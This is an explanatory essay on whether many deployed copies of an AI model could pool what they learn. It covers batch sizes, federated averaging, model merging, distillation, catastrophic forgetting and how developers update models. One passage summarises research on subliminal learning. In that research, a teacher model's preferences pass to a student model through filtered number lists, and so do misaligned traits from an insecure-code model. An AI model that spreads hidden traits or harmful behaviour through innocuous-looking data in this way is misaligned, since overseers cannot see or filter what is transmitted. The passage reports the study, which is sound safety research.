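Merrill and colleagues also calculated the gradient noise scale for both models and found that it underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. This may be partly because the 2018 derivation assumes a simpler optimizer than Adam. The trade-off curve itself has held up better than the use of the noise scale to predict where it bends. Bergsma and colleagues found that the curve fitted their runs well except at very small batches. Developers are therefore better off measuring the critical batch size directly. It may also depend on the training recipe. In *Rethinking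 Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens lost almost nothing with batches of up to 2 million tokens, although the formula above would put the critical size at 1.2 million.

Deployed copies have already finished pre-training, though, and would learn through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. There is little evidence about batch size in fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) note in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the literature on batch size is almost entirely about pre-training. In their experiments at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, which used 5,000 examples and batches of 8 to 64, smaller batches reached a lower error in one pass through the data. This is expected from the trade-off when data is scarce, but it doesn't establish the critical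 batch size.

Two other experiments trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay unchanged. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that, with the number of updates fixed, larger batches improved accuracy only up to a threshold. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that a small model's best score on mathematics problems began to fall once batches reached 256 examples, even after the researchers retuned the step size. Both limits were far below a million examples per batch.

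Reinforcement learning has better evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-weight model on competition mathematics with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. They increased the step size with the square root of the batch and recorded what it took to reach 77% on two recent American competition papers:

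| Answers per update | Updates | Answers used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Raising the number of answers per update from 1,024 to 8,192 did not reduce how much the model learned from each answer. Above that, it needed 1.6 times as many answers to learn the same amount. These numbers are coarse because the team tested the model only at intervals, but the limit appears to be roughly 10,000 answers per update, close to that in the worked example. A million copies that each solved one problem a day would produce enough answers daily for about 120 batches of 8,192. The step size also mattered. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch without changing the step size, the model needed 67% more answers.

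Training on longer tasks can probably benefit from more copies. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, show that when the only reward comes at the end of a task, an upper limit on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions. An agent that gets one reward for 200 actions learns very little about which ones helped. In their simulations of a swinging pendulum, when each attempt lasted 5 actions, GRPO needed batches of only 4 attempts to overtake a rival method that uses a second network to reduce the noise. When each attempt lasted 200 actions, GRPO needed batches of about 65,000 to overtake the version of the rival method that relied most on the second network, and at that size it only matched the other versions. The noise scale may grow more slowly in practice, since the theorem only sets an upper limit. For language-model agents working at a computer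 terminal, Wei and colleagues tested batches only up to 2,048.

### Copies that drift apart

So far every copy has gone back to the same weights after each update. Google's researchers had a reason to relax this in the 2010s, because they wanted to improve phone keyboards using what people typed without collecting the text. Phones have slow connections and can't exchange gradients thousands of times an hour. In 2017 Brendan McMahan and colleagues published a method called federated averaging, which goes like this:

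1. The server sends its current weights to a random selection of phones.
2. Each phone trains on its own data for several steps, so the phones' weights drift apart.
3. Each phone sends back its new weights, or the change in them.
4. The server averages these in proportion to how much data each phone had, and starts the next round from the average.

If each phone takes only one step, this is the same as ordinary gradient averaging. With more steps, the two methods differ, because each phone computes its second gradient at weights that no other phone has. McMahan's team found that federated averaging usually works anyway. In a test on handwritten digits distributed randomly among simulated phones, it needed about 35 times fewer rounds of communication than sending a gradient after every step. When most of the phones held only two of the ten digits, it needed about three times fewer.

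The common starting point was essential. McMahan's team trained two networks on separate small samples of digits and averaged their weights. The average was better than either network when both had started from the same random weights, but much worse than either when they had started from different ones. Swapping two of a neural network's internal units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Networks with different starting points therefore store what they learn in different units, and averaging them mixes units that are unrelated.

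Google used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. Its researchers reported in 2018 that the resulting model predicted words better than one trained on the company's servers, partly because what people type on their phones is better training data. Phones took part only while idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. The model had 1.4 million weights, so it was easy to send back and forth. Each round needed only a few hundred phones.

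DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to language models in data centres. Each group of machines trains separately for around 500 steps, using Adam. The groups then average the changes in their weights and treat the result as a single gradient for updating the shared weights. This update uses momentum, which carries over part of the updates from previous rounds. In the first experiments, eight groups matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less often, and they still did well when each group trained on text from different topics.

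A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges a portion of the weights at a time, keeps training during the transfer and sends low-precision numbers. It cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with similar quality. That year, Google's researchers also found that the method's loss in quality grew with the number of groups but shrank as models got bigger. In 2026 Google DeepMind described Decoupled DiLoCo, in which a slow or broken group no longer holds up the others. *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (Huh, 2024) proposes a related method that trains LoRA adapters on many workers in parallel and repeatedly merges them into one large model.

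With these methods, copies can train for hundreds of steps without contact and still combine well. But the language-model experiments used a few large groups that each saw a lot of data. A million copies that each trained on one day of conversations would be closer to training on phones, with a model perhaps a million times bigger. It's hard to see why a company that already has the conversation logs would train this way.

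### Merging specialists

People arguing online about future AI disagree about whether fine-tunes are "composable". One side says they obviously are, since a fine-tune is only a series of gradient steps. Developers already train across thousands of processors that work from slightly outdated weights, and they lose some efficiency but still get one working model. On this view, the copies would do their ordinary work and occasionally send a few kilobytes of text about a hard case to a central cluster, which would keep training and distribute new weights within hours.

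The other side argues that a company would do better to run specialists than a million identical copies. A model trained only on DNA sequences, for example, should predict DNA better than an equally large model also trained on computer code. But specialists have different weights, so an update made for one may not suit another. The first side doubts that specialisation helps so much, and answers that specialists could still share updates within their own family.

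Both sides are right, but about different cases. The first side describes central training on logs, or copies that synchronise often. The second is concerned with copies that have trained separately for a long time, and experiments on model merging are directly relevant to that case.

The simplest way to merge specialists is to add up their weight differences. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues named this task arithmetic. If θ₀ is the original model and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are versions fine-tuned for different tasks, then

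θ_merged = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + …]

where λ is a number, usually below 1, that the developer adjusts by testing. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, a tax specialist raises it to 0.53 and a Portuguese specialist lowers it to 0.49. With λ at 1, the merged weight is 0.52, so the tax specialist loses a third of its change and the Portuguese specialist's is reversed. Merging works when specialists mostly change different things. Later methods try to reduce the conflicts, for example by discarding small changes and keeping only those that agree with the majority's direction.

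The losses grow with the number of specialists. In a standard test with a small image-recognition model, eight separate specialists average about 90% accuracy on their own tasks, and task arithmetic merges them into a model that gets about 70%. The original model gets 48%, so the merged model keeps a good part of what the specialists learned. But a single model trained on all eight datasets together gets about 89%, so the network has room for all eight skills and the loss comes from merging. In 2024 Ke Wang and colleagues extended the test to more tasks. Task arithmetic retained about 76% of the specialists' accuracy with eight tasks, 72% with 14 and 67% with 20. With 20 tasks, the merged model was only a few points better than the original.

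Google researchers merged up to eight specialist models, each with up to 64 billion weights, and found that merging worked better with larger models and with better starting models. Some companies merge models in production. Cohere's 2025 report on its Command A model describes training experts in several areas separately and then merging their weights. Still, a company that has the data for all its specialists would usually lose less performance by training one model on all of it. Merging is most attractive when a company has only the finished weights or wants separate teams to work at their own pace.

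### Teaching one model from several

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, so it can combine specialists without changing their weights. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes a version with several teachers. The company used large amounts of reinforcement learning to fine-tune specialists from the same base model in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then wrote training examples in their areas, and the final model trained on all of them. It performed slightly worse than the specialists, but DeepSeek says further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

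Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash, published around the same time, describes a more direct method. The student writes its own answer to a problem, and the specialist for that subject assigns a probability to each token the student chose. Training then moves the student towards tokens to which the specialist gives high probability. The corrections apply to mistakes the student actually makes, because it writes the answers itself, and it gets a correction for every token instead of a single score at the end.

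Hinton called teaching by imitation slow and painful, and it is, compared with averaging weights. Each specialist has to generate or grade a lot of text, and the student has to be trained in every area. But distillation works better than averaging when the specialists have diverged widely, because their weight changes don't have to be compatible. The published cases involve only a few teachers, so they show little about what happens with hundreds. With that many, a fixed training budget would allow less training on each subject, and the student could forget some of the earlier subjects while learning later ones.

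Ordinary distillation can work between unrelated models, because the student learns from the meaning of the text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning, a kind of transfer that works only between related models. They instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the ordinary copy named the owl 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

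The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass the preference on to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It also didn't occur when the student only read the lists in its input, with its weights fixed. Cloud's team proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, a small enough gradient step towards the teacher's outputs can't move it away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about, which helps explain these results. The lists apparently carry traces of the teacher's weight changes, and only a network with the same internal arrangement responds to them in the same way.

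Copies of one model meet this condition perfectly. They can learn things from each other's text that no reader would find in it, which supports Hinton's view that identical weights are a real advantage. But faults can spread the same way, which is a problem for anyone who plans to combine what the copies learn. In another of the team's experiments, a teacher model trained to write insecure code passed on harmful behaviour through lists of numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

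## What a weight update does to the rest of the model

Even if the updates from a million copies combine perfectly, they can produce a worse model. Premise 4 requires the model to keep its old abilities and to apply the new lesson in cases the copies never encountered. An assistant that learns from the clerk in Leeds to put the day first in dates shouldn't get worse at Portuguese. It should also work out that "10/07" on one of the firm's old invoices means 10 July.

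### Why new learning erases old learning

A filing cabinet keeps each document in its own place, so adding one doesn't disturb the others. In a neural network, each weight contributes to many different answers. A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem:

answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), with both weights at 1. A new task then requires an output of 3 for the inputs (1, 0). The second input is 0, so the gradient for w₂ is 0, and training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new task right, but its output for (1, 1) has risen from 2 to 4.

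The network could have learned both tasks, since the weights 3 and −1 give the right answer on both. Training on the new task alone doesn't find these weights, because only that task's error guides the updates. Alternating between the two tasks would find them.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this can be. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. Once it knew them all, they trained it only on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within five rounds, the network got only about a fifth of the original sums right, and after 15 rounds it got none right. Children don't forget how to add one when they learn to add two. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

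### The classical remedies

An article by IBM sorts the usual remedies into three groups: replaying old data, limiting changes to important weights, and adding new capacity.

Replay means mixing old examples into the new training data, as alternating between the two tasks does. It works well, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that the amount of material to rehearse grows with the model's experience. Modern models also go through several kinds of training, so developers have to protect their ability to follow instructions as well as their knowledge.

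Replay adds proportionally less compute to a large update than to a small one. Suppose that replaying 1% of Llama 3's training text, or 150 billion tokens, is enough to protect a model. That would add about a fifth to the compute needed to train on a day's traffic from a million copies. Replaying the same amount after every correction from a clerk would take vastly more compute than learning the correction itself. Replay is therefore much better suited to large pooled updates than to learning from one conversation at a time, provided that the developer still has the old data.

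The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. After the old task, the developer estimates how much each weight matters to it. Training on the new task then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer doesn't need to keep the old data, but the model learns less. In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to the old task. If the penalty counts as much as the new task's error, w₁ settles at 2 and w₂ stays at 1. The network then outputs 3 instead of 2 on the old task and 2 instead of 3 on the new one. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so training misses the solution in which both weights move and their changes cancel out.

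Adding capacity gives each new task its own weights, so the model grows with each task, and something has to decide which additions to use for a given input. A LoRA adapter adds relatively few weights. For a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million), an adapter of rank 32 (a measure of its size) adds about 262,000, or 1.6% of the layer's total. The developer trains only the added weights and can later remove them to restore the original model exactly.

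Freezing the original weights doesn't prevent forgetting while the adapter is in use, because the adapter changes the layer's output for old questions as well as new ones. A 2024 study by Dan Biderman and others, cited by Lin and colleagues, found that LoRA forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning but also learns less. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

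### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using much longer training sequences than most studies of forgetting use.

Researchers paired the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to give a neural network a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. The tasks stayed equally difficult throughout. Each test covered only the pair the network had just studied, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower the score. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which can learn only very simple patterns, and with some settings it did worse.

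Learning can break down even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk across a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. In reinforcement learning, the robot's behaviour determines what data it gets, so the data changes when its behaviour changes.

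In both experiments, many of the network's units stopped responding to almost all inputs. The Adam optimizer made the problem worse. A penalty on large weights helped and kept the image network improving over at least 5,000 tasks. The best remedy was continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values.

Dohare and colleagues didn't test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost far too much. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that covers them in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*. They calculate how learning one token changes the model's other predictions. Some forgetting comes from a direct conflict between two lessons, and some from many small changes that add up. Over a longer period, updates also change the internal structure that later lessons act through,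 so those lessons have less effect. The theory makes plasticity loss in language models plausible, but it doesn't establish how many updates would cause it. A company that updated its model daily would reach 2,000 updates in five and a half years, though a day of mixed conversations is a much smaller change than a switch from cats and houses to stop signs and school buses.

### Why some training forgets less

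How a model learns a new task affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers written by someone else. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, an open language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare models with the same level of skill.

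The language model's scores on six general benchmarks barely changed as it improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but improvement through supervised fine-tuning came with substantial forgetting. When the new task was mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning were accompanied by a sharp drop in performance on other tasks.

To see why, imagine a question with two acceptable answers. The original model gives a wrong answer half the time, answer A 40% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever succeeds, so it tends towards 80% A and 20% B, which keeps the model's old preference. If the person who wrote the training data happened to use answer B every time, supervised fine-tuning tends towards 100% B. Both models are now always right, but the second has changed much more. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures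 the change:

KL = Σ p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

It comes to 0.69 for the first model and 2.30 for the second.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model would forget about everything else. (Averaging over the old model's answers gave the best predictions, but averaging over the new model's answers also worked well.) The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network trained on images, and 71% in the language models. Several measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the small network, which suggests that penalties on weight changes penalize the wrong quantity.

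When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network supervised labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the advantage doesn't come from the rewards themselves. But they tested only one new task at a time, and they don't know why a large change on the new task damages other abilities or whether the rule holds for the biggest models. Reinforcement learning also needs a correct answer to reward, and a model that has never heard of an earthquake could guess for a very long time before it named the right town.

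The effect of model size is unclear too. Shenfeld and colleagues cite evidence that bigger models with more pre-training forget less, while Transformer reports some evidence that bigger language models may forget more.

Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by changing which weights an update can reach. They replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which each token looks up only a few. Updating every slot that a new fact used still caused a lot of forgetting, because some of those slots also did general work such as handling grammar. So they scored each slot:

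score = (share of this batch's lookups) × ln[1,001 / (number of background batches that used the slot + 1)]

The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary text. A slot that every background batch used scores zero because its second factor is ln(1), which is 0, while the second factor for a slot that none of them used is about 6.9. Training then changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, one per update, and measured its performance on a different set of general-knowledge questions. That score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method. The model learned at least as much with the sparse method as with the other two. In another test, the model learned 1,824 Wikipedia passages in sequence, and the sparse method again caused much less forgetting than the alternatives.

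The trivia test was deliberately harsh, since each update consisted entirely of paraphrases of one fact. A batch drawn from thousands of unrelated conversations is closer to ordinary training and would probably do less damage. The method also requires memory layers, which most models don't have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding them to pre-trained models, and reports minimal forgetting where ordinary fine-tuning severely damaged reasoning.

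### Learning a sentence without learning the fact

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model can learn a sentence and still fail to draw an obvious conclusion from it. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could complete the sentence when given her name, but when given the description and asked for the name, they were no more likely to produce hers than a random one (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024).

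The effect also shows up with real people. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The Decoder quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers, as saying they saw no improvement between models with 350 million and 175 billion weights.

The standard training objective gives a good explanation of the reversal curse. When a model learns to predict the next word, a sentence that puts a name before a description trains it to get from the name to the description, but not from the description to the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this by comparing Llama, which learns by next-word prediction, with GLM, which also learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides. GLM got about 80% on a reversal test and Llama got 0%.

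Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared learning through weights with learning from context. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either by fine-tuning it or by putting the documents in its input. The fine-tuned model had close to zero accuracy on the reversed questions about the invented celebrities. With the documents in context, the model got nearly all of them right.

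The gap was smaller for facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen's team built an artificial world of 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with nonsense words for everything. After fine-tuning on 2,200 short articles about this world, the model did somewhat better than chance on reversals, probably because related facts helped it. For example, knowing that eagles have wings makes it easier to guess that an eagle is a bird. In-context learning still did better overall, but neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in the articles.

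Training on pooled customer conversations will often have this problem. If a conversation mentions that a part fits a certain boiler, training on the log may help the model answer questions about the part but not questions about the boiler.

Developers can deal with this by training on many versions of the same lesson. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on every passage twice, once in the normal order and once reversed, with names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversals but doubled the number of training tokens. Lampinen's team had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, then read the documents together and write down conclusions that connected them. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity test, and often better on the other tests.

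If a developer generated five tokens of new training text for every token that a million copies processed, the total would reach 3.6 trillion tokens in a single day, almost a quarter of the amount used to train Llama 3. Because of the extra computation, the developer would have to choose which conversations to generate training text from.

### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that trains a model to do this rewriting well. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights, short passages and asked it to list their implications. The model wrote five alternative sets of notes for each passage. The researchers fine-tuned a temporary version of the model on each set, tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the text, and trained the original model to write more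 notes like those that led to the best scores. They did this for two rounds of 50 passages each.

They then tested the method on new passages. Some updates covered one passage and others covered 200 together:

| Text used for the update | Correct, one passage | Correct, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
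| Passage and notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage itself was almost useless, so a system that simply trained on its own logs might learn very little from them. SEAL's notes worked slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. But even after the best update, the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly, although it could understand the passages when they were in its input. The method also needs questions with known answers, and evaluating each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds because it involved fine-tuning and testing a model.

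SEAL doesn't include anything to prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues made eight updates in a row, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely. *STABLE* (2025) proposes checking each update and rejecting or shrinking any that would do too much damage.

### Turning context into weights

If a model can use a document better when the document is in its input than after training on it, a developer can use the model with the document as a teacher for the same model without it. In self-distillation, the student gets only the question and writes an answer. The teacher, which is the same model with a worked example added to its input, corrects that answer token by token, as Xiaomi's specialists did for their student.

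*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B. On a tool-use task, the model got 42% right by itself and 100% with a suitable example in its input, so the model with the example was a good teacher. The teacher was also close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. By the rule in *RL's Razor*, training towards the teacher should therefore cause less forgetting.

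The new knowledge also generalised. They took Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model couldn't have seen, and asked both direct questions and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year:

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
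| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the input, no training | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as putting the article in the input. To test retention, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. The model kept its earlier skills as it learned later ones when trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated as soon as training moved to the next.

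Three skills make a short sequence, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of earlier abilities remains. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that is good at using context. On the science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four percentage points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion. It may therefore work better still on the much larger models that companies deploy. Those results used expert examples, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

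*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports that training a model on its own outputs generally causes less forgetting than training it on outputs from another source. A mathematical analysis in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning on a single task, so self-distillation should help mainly when a model learns several tasks in sequence. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that the original self-distillation method puts too much weight on learning because it moves the student all the way to the teacher, and proposes a target between the two.

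### Weights that change during use

Test-time training happens during use. The system changes some of its weights in response to the input it is working on. To solve a visual puzzle from three worked examples, for instance, it can rotate and flip the examples to make more of them, train a small adapter on the results for a minute or so, and then answer. Zweiger and colleagues applied SEAL to a model with a billion weights, using eight such puzzles that they had selected because test-time training could solve them. The model chose its own training recipe for each attempt, and 72.5% of the recipes led to the right answer, compared with 20% before SEAL's training. The model solved none of the puzzles from the examples in its input alone.

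*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these methods train for a single input or task, or for a fixed set of them, and then reset the weights. The reset prevents forgetting from building up, but it also discards what the model learned.

Titans, a design that Google researchers published in December 2024, builds changing weights into the model. Alongside a core that stays fixed during use, it has a small neural network that acts as a memory. As each piece of text arrives, the memory network tries to recall what goes with it, and the error produces a gradient. Surprising text gives a large gradient and so changes the memory more. In symbols:

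Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − ε∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M stands for the memory's weights, xₜ for the newest text and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the error. S carries some of the recent surprise forward, ε sets the step size, and α is the fraction of the old memory removed at each update. The published models had up to 760 million weights. The longest tests used more than 2 million tokens, which is only about three days of work for a copy that runs at human speed.

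Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this idea to several speeds. Some parts of the network change quickly in response to the immediate context, others change slowly to capture more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. Keeping most of the old knowledge in the slow parts is meant to prevent new material from overwriting it. Google built a prototype called Hope, with up to 1.3 billion weights. IBM reports that it did better than a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, on tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning, and better than some rival designs at finding details in long texts. Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, said the results don't resolve the problem of forgetting. He added that a model that keeps changing could behave differently for different users, which makes it harder to secure and trust.

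Those differences also complicate shared learning, because the copies no longer have identical weights. The developer could merge only what the fixed parts learn, or collect the logs and train centrally, but either way the fast memories would remain private to each copy.

### How long the sequences are

None of these experiments shows a large language model learning through a long series of updates without loss. The longest sequence involved a fairly small model, and the bigger models went through only a few updates:

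| Method | Weights in the model | Longest sequence | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 3 billion (language), 7 billion (robot) | 1 new task | Little change |
| Sparse memory (Lin and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 passages | Score on other questions fell 11% after the 1,000 facts |
| SEAL (Zweiger and colleagues) | 7 billion | 8 passages | Gradual decline |
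| Self-distillation (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 7 billion | 3 skills | Earlier skills held, with some loss of general ability |

Two papers from later in 2026 don't change this picture much. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps weight changes so small that the compressed file a developer distributes stays exactly the same. After four successive updates, the model could still recall 31% of what it had initially recalled from the first. Each update left about 82.5% of the remaining room for learning, so twelve would use up about 90% of the original room. Some of the loss comes from the method's limits on the weights, and other methods might do better.

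In November 2026 Mirtaheri and colleagues reported a more encouraging result with a 9-billion-weight model. They kept updating one adapter through streams of 21 to 44 related tasks. Adding weight updates from reinforcement learning improved the average success rate, but keeping past attempts in context helped much more. They studied how well an agent adapts to one environment, which they distinguish from preserving its general abilities.

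Steinhardt's projection implies something like 365 updates a year, so even small losses matter if they compound. A model that kept 99% of an old ability after each daily update would have less than 3% of it left after a year. At 99.9% it would keep 69%, and at 99.99% it would keep 96%. Lin's sparse method lost about 0.01% per update, but each update taught only one fact. If every day's update contained 1,000 facts and did as much damage as Lin's whole sequence of updates, only 3% of the ability would remain after a month. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a developer could mix the day's lessons together, replay old data and reject any update that failed its tests.

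## How deployed models are updated in practice

To update a model daily, a company would have to turn customers' conversations into new weights overnight. This seems to take months for the general-purpose models that most people use, but a few narrower products have done it in hours. Those products are the best evidence on whether ordinary use produces a training signal (premise 5) and whether developers can apply updates quickly (premise 6).

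### From a conversation to new weights

On 7 October the clerk in Leeds tells the assistant that the firm puts the day first in dates. The developer needs permission before it can train a model on that remark. According to Anthropic (2026), the training data for its Claude models may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly allowed it to train on. Under its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. Its separate terms for business customers rule out training by default, and OpenAI's business products had the same default in 2025. Developers therefore often can't use the conversations that contain the most on-the-job experience. The clerk's invoicing firm is probably a business customer, so the remark would most likely not be used for training.

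If the firm agrees, the developer filters the logs. Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and sorting text with automatic classifiers, and a careful company would also remove names and account numbers. The developer then has to decide how to use the remark in training. It could use the remark to write an example of a good invoice, or to give a low score to the answer that put the month first.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the remaining steps for ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes a pre-trained model on good answers written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Its staff test many small changes separately and combine them into one candidate, which goes through automated tests, safety tests and hands-on sessions with experts.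 OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had five major updates in its first year.

### How long it takes

Companies don't publish how long a conversation takes to affect a model's weights. The closest public measure is the gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release, which depends on the cutoff used. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed both the date of each model's latest training data and the date up to which its knowledge is most reliable. The two dates were five months apart for two of the three models.

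By November, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave one date, June 2026, for all four of its current models, most likely the date up to which their knowledge is reliable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 for the slightly older Claude Opus 5. Anthropic lists the release months of the three 5.5 models, and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 arrived in November.

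| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 5 months |

Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives an August 2025 cutoff for Opus 4.6, which came out six months later, in February 2026. The gap between cutoff and release has been between two and six months. By this measure, Fable 5.2 would not have been trained on what the clerk said on 7 October, since Anthropic released it only a month later. The delay for conversations could be shorter, since a developer can add recent logs late in fine-tuning, or much longer if the developer doesn't use the logs right away.

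The single day in premise 6 is a fairer comparison for these months than the hour in Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?*. That hour is the time a million copies need to gather a lifetime's experience, and he gave no figure for the delay before an update.

If a developer releases an updated model every three months, a million copies would gather about 250,000 years of experience between releases, and the developer could in principle train on all of it at once. But the copies would get only four rounds of learning a year, compared with 365 if they were updated daily, so they would have few chances to build on what they learned in the previous round.

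### What users reveal

A conversation doesn't include a right answer, so the developer has to find something else in it that separates good work from bad. Each available signal leaves out something important.

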